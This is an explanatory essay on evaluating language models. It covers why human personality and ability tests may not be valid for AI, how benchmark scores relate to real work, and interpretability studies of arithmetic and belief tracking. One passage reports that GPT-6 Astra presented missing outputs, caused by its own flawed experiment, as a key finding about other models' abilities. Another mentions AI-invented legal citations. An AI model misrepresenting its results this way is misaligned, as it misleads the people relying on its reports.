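Tom Sühr and colleagues describe the process in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper revised in May 2026, using a personality questionnaire as their example. Psychologists observe that people differ in behavior and preferences, then propose a few traits that would explain the differences, such as the Big Five: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

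Next, the test developers write statements that people high in a given trait should agree with, and try them on a sample of the test's intended population, here English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. If the answers do not group together as the theory predicts, the developers revise the statements and try again. They also check the chosen statements on held-back data, in case some worked only by chance. They can then use the scores to predict how other people from the same population will behave.

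The sample included no language models, so nobody knows whether the statements work the same way for them. Even with people, examiners would not give the SAT, a test for older teenagers, to young children. The position paper compares testing a model in this way to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. The comparison slightly prejudges the issue, because we know that a robot has no pulse, but we don't know whether a model has anything like a given human trait.

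### When a test works equally well in two groups

The simplest model of how a trait affects an answer is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ · ξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the answer to statement i and ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept αᵢ is the answer we would expect from someone with an average level of the trait (ξ = 0). The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait. The last term, εᵢ, is noise, which covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood. If the intercept is 3 and the loading is 0.6, we would expect someone one unit above average to answer 3.6.

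A test has measurement invariance if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of answers and g is the group that the test-taker belongs to. In other words, once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. Suppose people in Boston and San Francisco are equally extraverted, but Bostonians are half a point less inclined to agree with "I feel comfortable around people". The test is then not invariant, and a comparison of averages would wrongly make Bostonians look introverted.

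Since the trait is hidden, researchers work from the correlations between answers. If two statements both reflect extraversion, with loadings of 0.6 and 0.7 on standardised scores, the equation predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between the answers. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide beforehand which statements belong to which trait, then measure how well that arrangement fits the data.

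To compare two groups, researchers first check that the arrangement fits each group separately. They then require both groups to have the same loadings, then the same intercepts, and finally the same amount of noise. If a requirement makes the fit clearly worse, the groups differ in that respect. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, as the Boston example shows.

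### How a model can look like a typical person

Suppose a model answers every statement in a personality test with 4, "agree a little", on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the statements are "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". Agreeing with the second counts against extraversion, so the psychologist reverse-keys it by subtracting the answer from 6. The model scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model therefore looks like a typical person, even though it agreed that it is both outgoing and quiet.

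Real models showed a milder version of this pattern. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. It measured "agree bias", the average score on normal items minus the average on reverse-keyed ones. This is 0 for a perfectly consistent person and 4 − 2 = 2 for the model in the example. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored about 1.5. GPT-4's bias was higher than 89% of people's, which is high but within the human range. The researchers suspect that human raters caused the bias during training by rewarding models that agreed with them.

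A model's average score on a personality test being close to the human average is poor evidence that the model has a personality. The psychologist Paul Meehl held that a good test should put a theory in "grave danger" of being refuted. Comparing averages hardly does this, because researchers can interpret a similar average as a human-like personality and a different average as a different personality.

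### One statement in people and in GPT-4

In an appendix to the position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare loadings for the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. The table shows its loading on each trait, with standardised scores.

| Trait | 470 people | 100 runs of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
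| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers reflected neuroticism about as much as open-mindedness, and none of its loadings reached 0.3, the usual minimum for counting a statement as a measure of a trait.

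However, the first column describes differences between 470 people, while the second describes differences between 100 runs of the same network, at a setting that makes its answers partly random. If one very inventive person took the test 100 times and forgot it each time, her answers might vary with her mood, and open-mindedness would explain little of that variation even though she had the trait. GPT-4's low loading could mean that it has no such trait or that the trait did not change from run to run. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

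Treating one model as a population is disputable, but a better sample is hard to put together. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, so they do not amount to 4,500 separate individuals.

The 2023 study created more variation by giving the models 100 different characters to play, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day. None of the models reproduced the five separate traits. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable, an arrangement with three facets per trait scored 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4. A simpler arrangement without facets scored 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, so it did not fit the human data well either. Adding a general tendency to agree brought the fit for people to about the acceptable level, but the calculation did not reach a solution for the models' answers.

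Because no arrangement fitted the models' answers, Sühr and colleagues could not test for equal loadings. Yet GPT-4 scored at least 0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent the answers to a set of statements are with one another. People scored 0.87, and 0.70 is usually considered acceptable. A researcher who reported only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

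This is good evidence against using the questionnaire on those three models as if they were people. It is weaker evidence about whether they have personalities of their own, because the experiment with characters tests how well a model can play other people.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

Most of the direct evidence of failed invariance comes from personality questionnaires, which differ from tests of belief and reasoning in an important way. A statement such as "I am outgoing" is about the test-taker, and there may be no true answer for a model to give. A letter-string problem has the same right answer whoever solves it. Agree bias also matters less, because a habit of agreeing does not help anyone work out where Sally will look for her marble. (It would help on KaBLE's questions about what the user believes, where the right answer is always Yes.)

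Invariance still matters for these tests, because a question can be easy for one group and hard for another for reasons unrelated to the ability. Psychologists often describe right-or-wrong questions with a curve,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a = 1, and an analogy in a reordered alphabet has a difficulty of 0 for people but 2 for models, because models have trouble counting letters. A person with an ability of 1 would solve it 73% of the time, while a model with exactly the same ability would solve it 27% of the time.

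A question shows what psychologists call differential item functioning (DIF) when the chance of a correct answer depends on a test-taker's background even after accounting for ability, as *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) explains. Detecting DIF requires answers from hundreds or thousands of test-takers in each group. A question that shows DIF is not always unfair. For example, if theory of mind includes following what someone else can see, a model that does badly only on questions about this has a real weakness in theory of mind.

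The check can also miss a difficulty that affects every problem, because researchers usually estimate ability from the same test. If every problem required counting letters, the models' total scores would fall along with their scores on each problem, and no single problem would stand out. Controlled changes to the task, such as numbering the letters, would still reveal the difficulty.

Some evidence comes from school tests. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared models' answers with students' on subjects including reading comprehension, history and economics. The models' answers correlated with the students', most strongly in reading comprehension, but not strongly enough for models to replace students in trials of new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*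 (2026) reports that questions can rank in much the same order of difficulty for models as for people, though this varies a lot between tests. In a Brazilian achievement test with 1,031 questions, ten models' answers made the questions look easier than they were for students. Models' results also vary much less than people's.

The questions that are hard for people partly match those that are hard for models, more closely in some subjects than in others. GPT-5.1's reversed order of difficulty on CogToM is a more extreme mismatch. These differences cast doubt on translating a total score into a human equivalent, though a correct answer to a new problem is still correct. For example, the claim that GPT-4 tracks false beliefs about as well as a six-year-old assumes that the stories are hard for GPT-4 in the same places as for a child.

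### A questionnaire that produced human-looking results

The most favourable evidence comes from a questionnaire about shopping. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, each rated from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether the recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. According to the theory behind the questionnaire, people who find a technology useful and easy to use are more likely to intend to use it.

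The researchers surveyed 248 Amazon customers and collected 500 sets of answers from each of four models. Models give nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers began each run with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with its earlier answers in view.

Li and colleagues tested five hypotheses about the models' answers:

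1. Statements about the same trait go together.
2. The three traits remain distinct from one another.
3. Usefulness and ease of use predict the intention to buy.
4. These relations match the ones found in people.
5. More capable models do better on all of this.

They report support for all five, except that LLaMA-2 failed the first. GPT-4o's loadings ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 and people's from 0.78 to 0.93. The table shows how strongly usefulness and ease of use were related to the intention to buy, and how much of its variation they explained together.

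| Respondents | Usefulness | Ease of use | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match people because every relation is positive and statistically significant. But ease of use matters about three times as much as usefulness for people, while usefulness matters more for all four models. A retailer that surveyed GPT-4o instead of its customers would probably improve the wrong thing. The study also checked only whether the loadings in each group were above 0.50, which is a much weaker requirement than equal loadings, and did not test for measurement invariance.

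GPT-3.5 was tested in both this study and the 2023 personality study, and did far better in this one, so the use of newer models cannot fully explain the improvement. Starting from a random answer is unlikely to explain it either, because Sühr and colleagues had tried something similar. The questionnaire itself may have been easier. It has no reverse-keyed statements, and some statements are close to paraphrases, such as "I will purchase products from Amazon next time I need them" and "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon". A model that repeated its first answer would get high loadings, but it would not keep the three traits distinct, so the models must also have responded to the content.

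GPT-4o's answers passed the usual checks on a measure of purchase intention, although it was not an Amazon customer and presumably had no intention of buying anything. Passing those checks is therefore not enough to show that a test-taker has the trait being measured. Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of psychological reasoning, meaning the ability to understand and predict people's thoughts and behaviour. This is more plausible than GPT-4o intending to buy something, since a model can predict how a customer's opinions are related without being a customer. On that interpretation, the reversed order is a mistake about people.

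### Networks of predicted relations

A nomological network is a web of predicted relations between an ability, other abilities and observable behaviour. Meehl and Lee Cronbach introduced the idea in 1955. They held that an ability's place in this network gives its name meaning. A single questionnaire can check only a few of the predicted relations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need to check many more before they say that a model reasons.

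For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities. People who reason well should be good at continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. They should also tend to have good working memory, which holds information while they use it. Emotional intelligence should be largely unrelated to reasoning.

A researcher would build a test for each narrow task and check that it agrees with independently built tests of the same task. She would then combine the tests into a reasoning score and check whether, across many models, the score relates to other abilities as predicted. This would be hard to do with people because each person would have to take dozens of tests, but a model can take them all.

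Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists in the test-taker and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet show this for something as complex as reasoning in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben doesn't object to that question, but thinks it does little to help researchers decide what reasoning is.

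One objection is that the network describes human minds. Freiesleben replies that people will understand "the model reasons" as they would if it were said about a person, so researchers should start with the human relations and revise them if necessary. This leaves researchers several ways to interpret a result such as strong reasoning but weak working memory, which some studies have found in models. They could blame the reasoning test, blame the memory test, or decide that the two abilities are less closely connected in models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. Unless researchers say in advance which results would count against their claims, they can explain away almost any result.

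Sühr and colleagues' position paper uses an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, to illustrate a further difficulty. Its makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The correlation may only show that larger models with more training data do better at most things. For the same reason, a correlation between reasoning and working memory is easy to find in a collection of large and small models. The prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated is riskier, but it could fail just because large models are better at both. Comparing models trained with about the same amount of computation would help with both problems.

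Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if an ability causes the scores, the correlations should appear, so checking for them can at least rule out some claims. If there is no such cause, he thinks a good match still partly justifies using the human word. The Amazon questionnaire is a reason to treat this justification as only partial.

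### Whether scores predict what models do at work

Within the network, employers mostly care about the relation between a score and later performance. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in a lawsuit involving Walmart for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Sühr and colleagues use the two events to illustrate the danger of trusting a system because it has passed a human exam.

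The case supports the warning but gives little evidence of how well the exam predicts legal work. Sühr and colleagues do not say which system the lawyers used. The lawyers had presumably passed a bar exam themselves, yet they did not check their citations. To measure predictive validity, a researcher would have to compare how often models with high and low exam scores invent cases.

Still, there is good reason to expect the exam to predict less for a model. Examiners do not need to test whether a candidate would make up a court decision, because very few people who know enough law to pass would do it, knowing that the other side will look it up. The exam relies on this without measuring it, so it could measure legal knowledge equally well in people and models and still be a worse guide to how a model will behave in practice.

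A more systematic check compares test scores with behaviour across several models. Jung and colleagues did this for tests of sexism, racism and morality in the 2026 version of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. According to Sühr and colleagues, the models' rankings on the tests did not match their rankings on related practical tasks closely enough to support using the tests on models.

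Epoch AI's trials of models on its own staff's tasks allow a similar comparison. In the November 2026 trial that Hong reported, the two models that roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index scored 17 points apart on those tasks.

A large gap in graded work between two models with the same index score can be weaker evidence against the index than it looks. Suppose the index correlated at 0.8 with graded work across many models, which would be very good, and work scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. Among models with the same index score, work scores would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 9 × √2 ≈ 13 points, so a gap of 17 points or more would occur nearly one time in five. Hong and colleagues reported that the previous versions of the two models had each scored 65% on the work a month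 earlier. Estimating how well the index predicts work would require many more models with a wide range of scores.

The gap shows that equal index scores do not guarantee equally good work. One reason is that an index combines scores for different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, while Claude led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from the separate scores.

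Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for employees also depends on which tasks it kept. In the October trial, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had removed another task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing that task makes sense if the aim is to find what models still cannot do, but it makes their overall result look worse. A score of 65% meant that the work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, not that the model could do 65% of the job, and every piece would have needed revision or been unusable.

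One of the failures shows what short test questions can miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that supplies the data and tests the analysis would not reveal this mistake, because someone else has already set up the experiment.

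Using realistic tasks does not guarantee that a score means the same for people and models. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark that experts built from real tasks in many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached the level of industry professionals on it while AI's economic effects remained small. The small effects are weak evidence against the benchmark, since businesses can be slow to adopt even a very good tool. The Remote Labor Index is a more direct comparison, because human judges decide whether an AI system's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2, succeeded on 6.3% of the projects. This low rate may partly reflect skills that GDPval tests less, since the freelance projects include architecture,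 animation and audio. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index came out.

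## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers who have only test scores, or even a large table of correlations between scores, must infer the process that produced the answers. They can do little else with people, because brain scans are coarse and they are not allowed to rewire a volunteer's brain to see what changes. If a language model's network is public, they can record every number it computes while it answers a question, change some of those numbers, and run the same question again.

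### Reading and altering a model's activity

Probing means training a simple program to decode information from a model's internal activity. For example, a researcher might record the activity for many sentences that mention a month and train the program to identify the month from the activity. If the program also works on new sentences, the activity contains that information.

A model may make no use of information that researchers can detect in its internal activity. You can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but muffling the noise will not slow the car. To find out what the activity causes, researchers alter it and watch whether the answer changes (intervention). They can set part of the activity to zero (ablation) or copy part of it from one run into another (patching). If copying a few numbers from the run on "6 + 8 =" into the run on "2 + 3 =" makes the model answer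 14, those numbers carried the sum.

### Adding by rotation

Arithmetic is the clearest case, because everyone agrees on the right answers and some networks reach them in a way that no person does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, where numbers start again after a limit, like the hours on a clock. Their main network used 113 numbers, but the method is easier to follow with 12. A six-hour shift that starts at 8 ends at 2, so 8 + 6 = 2.

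The network treats numbers as rotations:

1. It turns each number into an angle. On a clock each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6.
2. It combines the two angles using the identities

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. This is the same position as 240° + 180° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this position. The number 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

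The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, almost as high as the correct answer, so the network does the same calculation on several circles with different spacing and adds up the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second circle, on which consecutive numbers are 150° apart.

| Possible answer to 8 + 6 | 30° circle | 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
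| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda's network relied on five circles to produce its answers. When the researchers removed the circles from its calculations, it did no better than chance, and when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network.

The network was trained on only 30% of the possible sums but learned to answer nearly all the others, so it was not relying on memorisation. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to deny that the network can add just because people don't add by multiplying cosines.

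Even on this small task, networks do not all learn the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method just described the "Clock" and reports that a slightly different network used another, the "Pizza". The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice the average falls in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network makes up for this by running several versions at once, each with its own circle. It got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

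According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm for modular addition when it is described abstractly enough. Whether two systems compute something in the same way can therefore depend on how detailed the description is. The same problem arises when asking whether a model tracks beliefs the way humans do.

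### Memorised answers that hide a general method

During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, Nanda's network memorised the sums, so it got those right and did badly on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the rotation method, yet its results on new sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only after that, as the memorised answers faded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as "heavily hampered" until then by noise from the memorised one.

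The researchers could follow this because they knew which circles the finished network would use. They removed all the network's other activity and measured how well it did with only those circles. This stripped-down version began to improve long before the full network improved on new sums. They also did the reverse, removing the circles and testing the network on the sums it had trained on. Early in training this did little harm, which showed that the network had got its perfect score on those sums by memorizing the answers.

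After 8,000 training passes, an ordinary test would have wrongly suggested that the network had only memorised answers. But saying that it could already add would go too far, because its rotation method was still improving and the network had to be altered internally before it gave right answers. Millière and Rathkopf do count such cases as competence hidden by interference. A safer reading is that the failure did not rule out a general method that was well developed but unfinished.

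### Six months after August

Language models use something similar, though they weren't built for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. All three represent a number on a kind of spiral, which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is even.

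To test whether GPT-J uses the spiral, the researchers changed one number in a sum and then patched in the position that the spiral predicts for the original number. This restored support for the original answer about 86% as much as patching in the model's real activity for that number. They could not isolate how the model combines two spirals into a third, so the second step of the method remains a hypothesis for language models.

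Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though probes find the months arranged in a circle inside the model, which would suggest that it moves halfway round from August. When the researchers patched activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about other months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 or, strangely, 114.

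The model does represent the months in a circle, but it does not use that circle to add, so anyone who had relied on the probe would have described the wrong method.

The same technique explained some of the model's mistakes. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct total is 30 (10 + 20) and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched from wrongly answered questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right answer. The low score is misleading if the test was meant to measure addition, because the conversion is then an auxiliary demand, but it is fair if the test was meant to measure skill with calendars, which includes the conversion.

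A person might well count August as 8, add 6 and subtract 12. At that level the model's method is fairly human, though it adds 8 and 6 using spirals, which is not how a person would do it.

### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

Steele, Wen and Han applied these techniques to belief in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026). They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The main experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

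The researchers guarded against the usual shortcuts. Each text mentions two colours, so the model cannot succeed by repeating the only one. The order of the sentences is random, so repeating the last colour does not work either. Any worked examples used different verbs and phrasing from the test. These precautions mattered. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a smaller model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.

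In other texts, the model has to infer a character's belief. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases.

Steele and colleagues then had a program search for small parts of the activity that would change the answer if copied from one text to another. They found two, which they call a slot and a router.

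The slot holds the colour. If Anna believes that the cup is blue and the researchers replace the slot with one from a text where the colour is red, the model's answer is that she thinks the cup is red. But the slot does not mark the colour as a belief. A slot found using questions about belief was 87% to 95% as effective on questions about reality, depending on the model. Stated and inferred beliefs also share much of the same slot.

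The router, at the end of the question, selects whose version the model reports. To show this, the researchers copied router activity from a text about a different object in a third colour, such as green, into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real colour. The model never answered green, as it would have if the router carried a colour. It switched every time to the colour Anna believed the cup to be. A second, largely separate router switched answers from belief to reality. Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

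The team also tested nested beliefs by asking the model what Anna thinks Ben thinks when Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model used the same slot as for simple beliefs, but had a new router for the nested question. These two results are preliminary because each comes from a single model.

Qwen's 7-billion-parameter pretrained model got 9% of plain nested questions right, compared with 94% for the version trained to follow instructions. But the pretrained model reached 99% or more when the prompt set out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Its low score on the plain questions was therefore at least partly due to how the researchers asked them.

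### Is this theory of mind by another method?

There is a good case for answering yes. The mechanism controls the answers, and the belief router still worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced". Nobody knows whether people use slots and routers, but a difference alone would not disqualify the model.

However, the mechanism does not seem to be specific to minds. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion study by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), reports that models handle paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations in much the same way. A part of the models' activity that controlled answers about one of these also controlled answers about the others, and belief did not stand out. A model can distinguish a green cup in a painting from the red cup on the table without any concept of a mistaken belief.

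This does not necessarily make the model different from us. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that listeners handle all these contexts in the same way, by setting up a partial scene and filling it in. But beliefs also have a logic of their own. Anna can believe that the mayor is rude without believing that her neighbour is rude, if she doesn't know that her neighbour is the mayor. Questions about the colour of a cup do not test whether a model follows this logic.

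The step from what Carol saw to what she thinks is closer to theory of mind, because paintings do not see anything. Steele and colleagues showed that the answers depend on this step but did not find the circuit that performs it. They also did not ask what Carol would do next, which is the question about Sally. The companion study worked mainly with three models of about 3 billion parameters. When the first study tested the same three without worked examples, they failed to infer beliefs reliably from what a character saw. Larger models might have more machinery specific to belief.

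So far, models seem to have a general way of recording which statements hold in which context, and to apply it to beliefs. That could be enough to pass many false-belief tests without relying on shortcuts, but it leaves out much of what psychologists mean by theory of mind.

### Machinery for minds and for hints

A model with a more general ability to reason about minds should also use it to understand people who do not say exactly what they mean, such as when they are being ironic. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested whether models use shared mechanisms for reasoning about minds and for pragmatic reasoning.

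Across 48 models, theory-of-mind scores and pragmatics scores correlated at 0.68. Even after accounting for model size, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then borrowed a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the regions involved in theory of mind by comparing people's brain activity during stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. The researchers gave 20 models similar false-belief stories and control stories, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. In each model, they picked out up to 1% of the units (individual positions in the model's lists of numbers), choosing those that responded most differently to the two kinds of story. They set those units to zero and retested the model. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that responded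 almost the same way to both kinds.

Removing the selected units lowered scores by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale used in the team's statistical analysis. Removing the comparison units, which had little to do with minds, caused drops about three quarters as large, so the differences were only 0.06 and 0.07. If the figures are log-odds, as is normal for this kind of analysis, 0.06 is a little over one percentage point for a model that gets 70% of questions right.

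The damage to pragmatics was also not reliably greater than to general language ability. Removing the units hurt entity tracking (remembering where things are and what has happened to them) about as much as it hurt theory of mind. The units may therefore help track any changing situation, much like the slots and routers. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They were puzzled that the units they found with stories about irony and deceit, the ones closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect.

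### Names, fits and larger models

A researcher looking for a belief router has chosen a name for the result before finding it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that this can lead people to project human concepts onto a network, because they can find a circuit that has little to do with how the network normally works. The search program adds to the risk. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who allows complicated enough translations between a network and an algorithm can match any network to any algorithm. They allowed only simple translations and compared their results with random parts of the network's activity. Their best safeguard was removing the routers from an otherwise normal run, which tests whether the model was using them before anyone interfered.

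The search can also miss information. A probe of the activity at a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the sentence was about belief or reality, although the slot at that word carried no such label. A model might use that information to answer a question that the researchers didn't test.

It is hard to know how far these findings extend to the strongest systems. Outside researchers cannot examine the internal workings of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, though their developers can. The studies here also mostly examined answers that a model gives at once, while the strongest models often reason at length in writing, which may involve different steps. The same pattern can also be more useful in some models than in others. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found repeating patterns in how all kinds of language models represent numbers, but only some combinations of data, design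 and training arranged the numbers so that a simple formula could tell them apart. Freiesleben points out that research into models' internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition, and remains fragmentary for broad abilities such as reasoning.

Within those limits, examining a model's internals can settle disputes that test scores cannot. Researchers have used this approach to show that a model that named the wrong month had often added correctly, and that a network that answered perfectly had memorised the answers. The same approach could help with the story of the transparent bag. If researchers could find where a model represents whether Sam sees the popcorn, they could correct only that representation and check whether the model's answer about her belief changed.

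Whether a model has beliefs is harder to settle this way. The router selects what Anna believes, not what the model believes, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether their findings meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. Even a complete description of the model's internal mechanisms would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires conscious experience.

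## Proposed alternatives to human tests

Researchers still need tests of some kind, because outsiders cannot look inside the strongest AI systems, and even those who can examine a model's internals have to decide which behaviour they want to explain. Some researchers want to borrow methods from the study of animals and infants. Others want to design tests for AI from scratch, or to rate tasks by the abilities they require. Still others would keep the human standard but state exactly what it includes.

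### Methods from the study of animals and infants

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as "the first thinking animal". He answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans did just as well when the trainer was away. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

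The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. The questioners did not know they were giving these signals, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

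Pfungst's controls worked because each removed something that a horse able to do arithmetic would not need. Earlier tests had ruled out cheating by the trainer, but not the possibility that questioners were unintentionally revealing the answer through their facial expressions.

A language model cannot see the tester's face, but it can pick up cues from the tester's wording. In the story about labeling a hard drive, the word "confusingly" is such a cue, though it points to the wrong answer. Pfungst's first control also applies here, so the person who writes the follow-up questions should not know the answer. Some of the mathematics that AI systems now do meets this condition automatically, because nobody can accidentally give away the proof of an unsolved problem.

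In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell uses the horse's story to argue that AI researchers should learn from people who study minds unlike their own. She takes the alien comparison from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who likened studying children to meeting aliens for the first time. Her other main example is a long dispute about babies.

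A 2007 study reported that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others. The babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back until a triangle pushed it to the top. In another scene, a square pushed it back down. In almost every trial, the baby reached for the helpful triangle. The researchers ran controls to check that babies did not simply prefer upward movement.

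In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top, and that nothing bounced in the other scene. The babies may just have liked the bouncing. Both explanations predict the same result in the original experiment, so Scarf's team moved the bounce to test between them.

| When the circle bounced | Prediction if babies prefer helpers | Prediction if babies like bouncing | What babies preferred |
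|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after the helpful push | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, after the unhelpful push | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| Both times | Helper | Neither | Neither |

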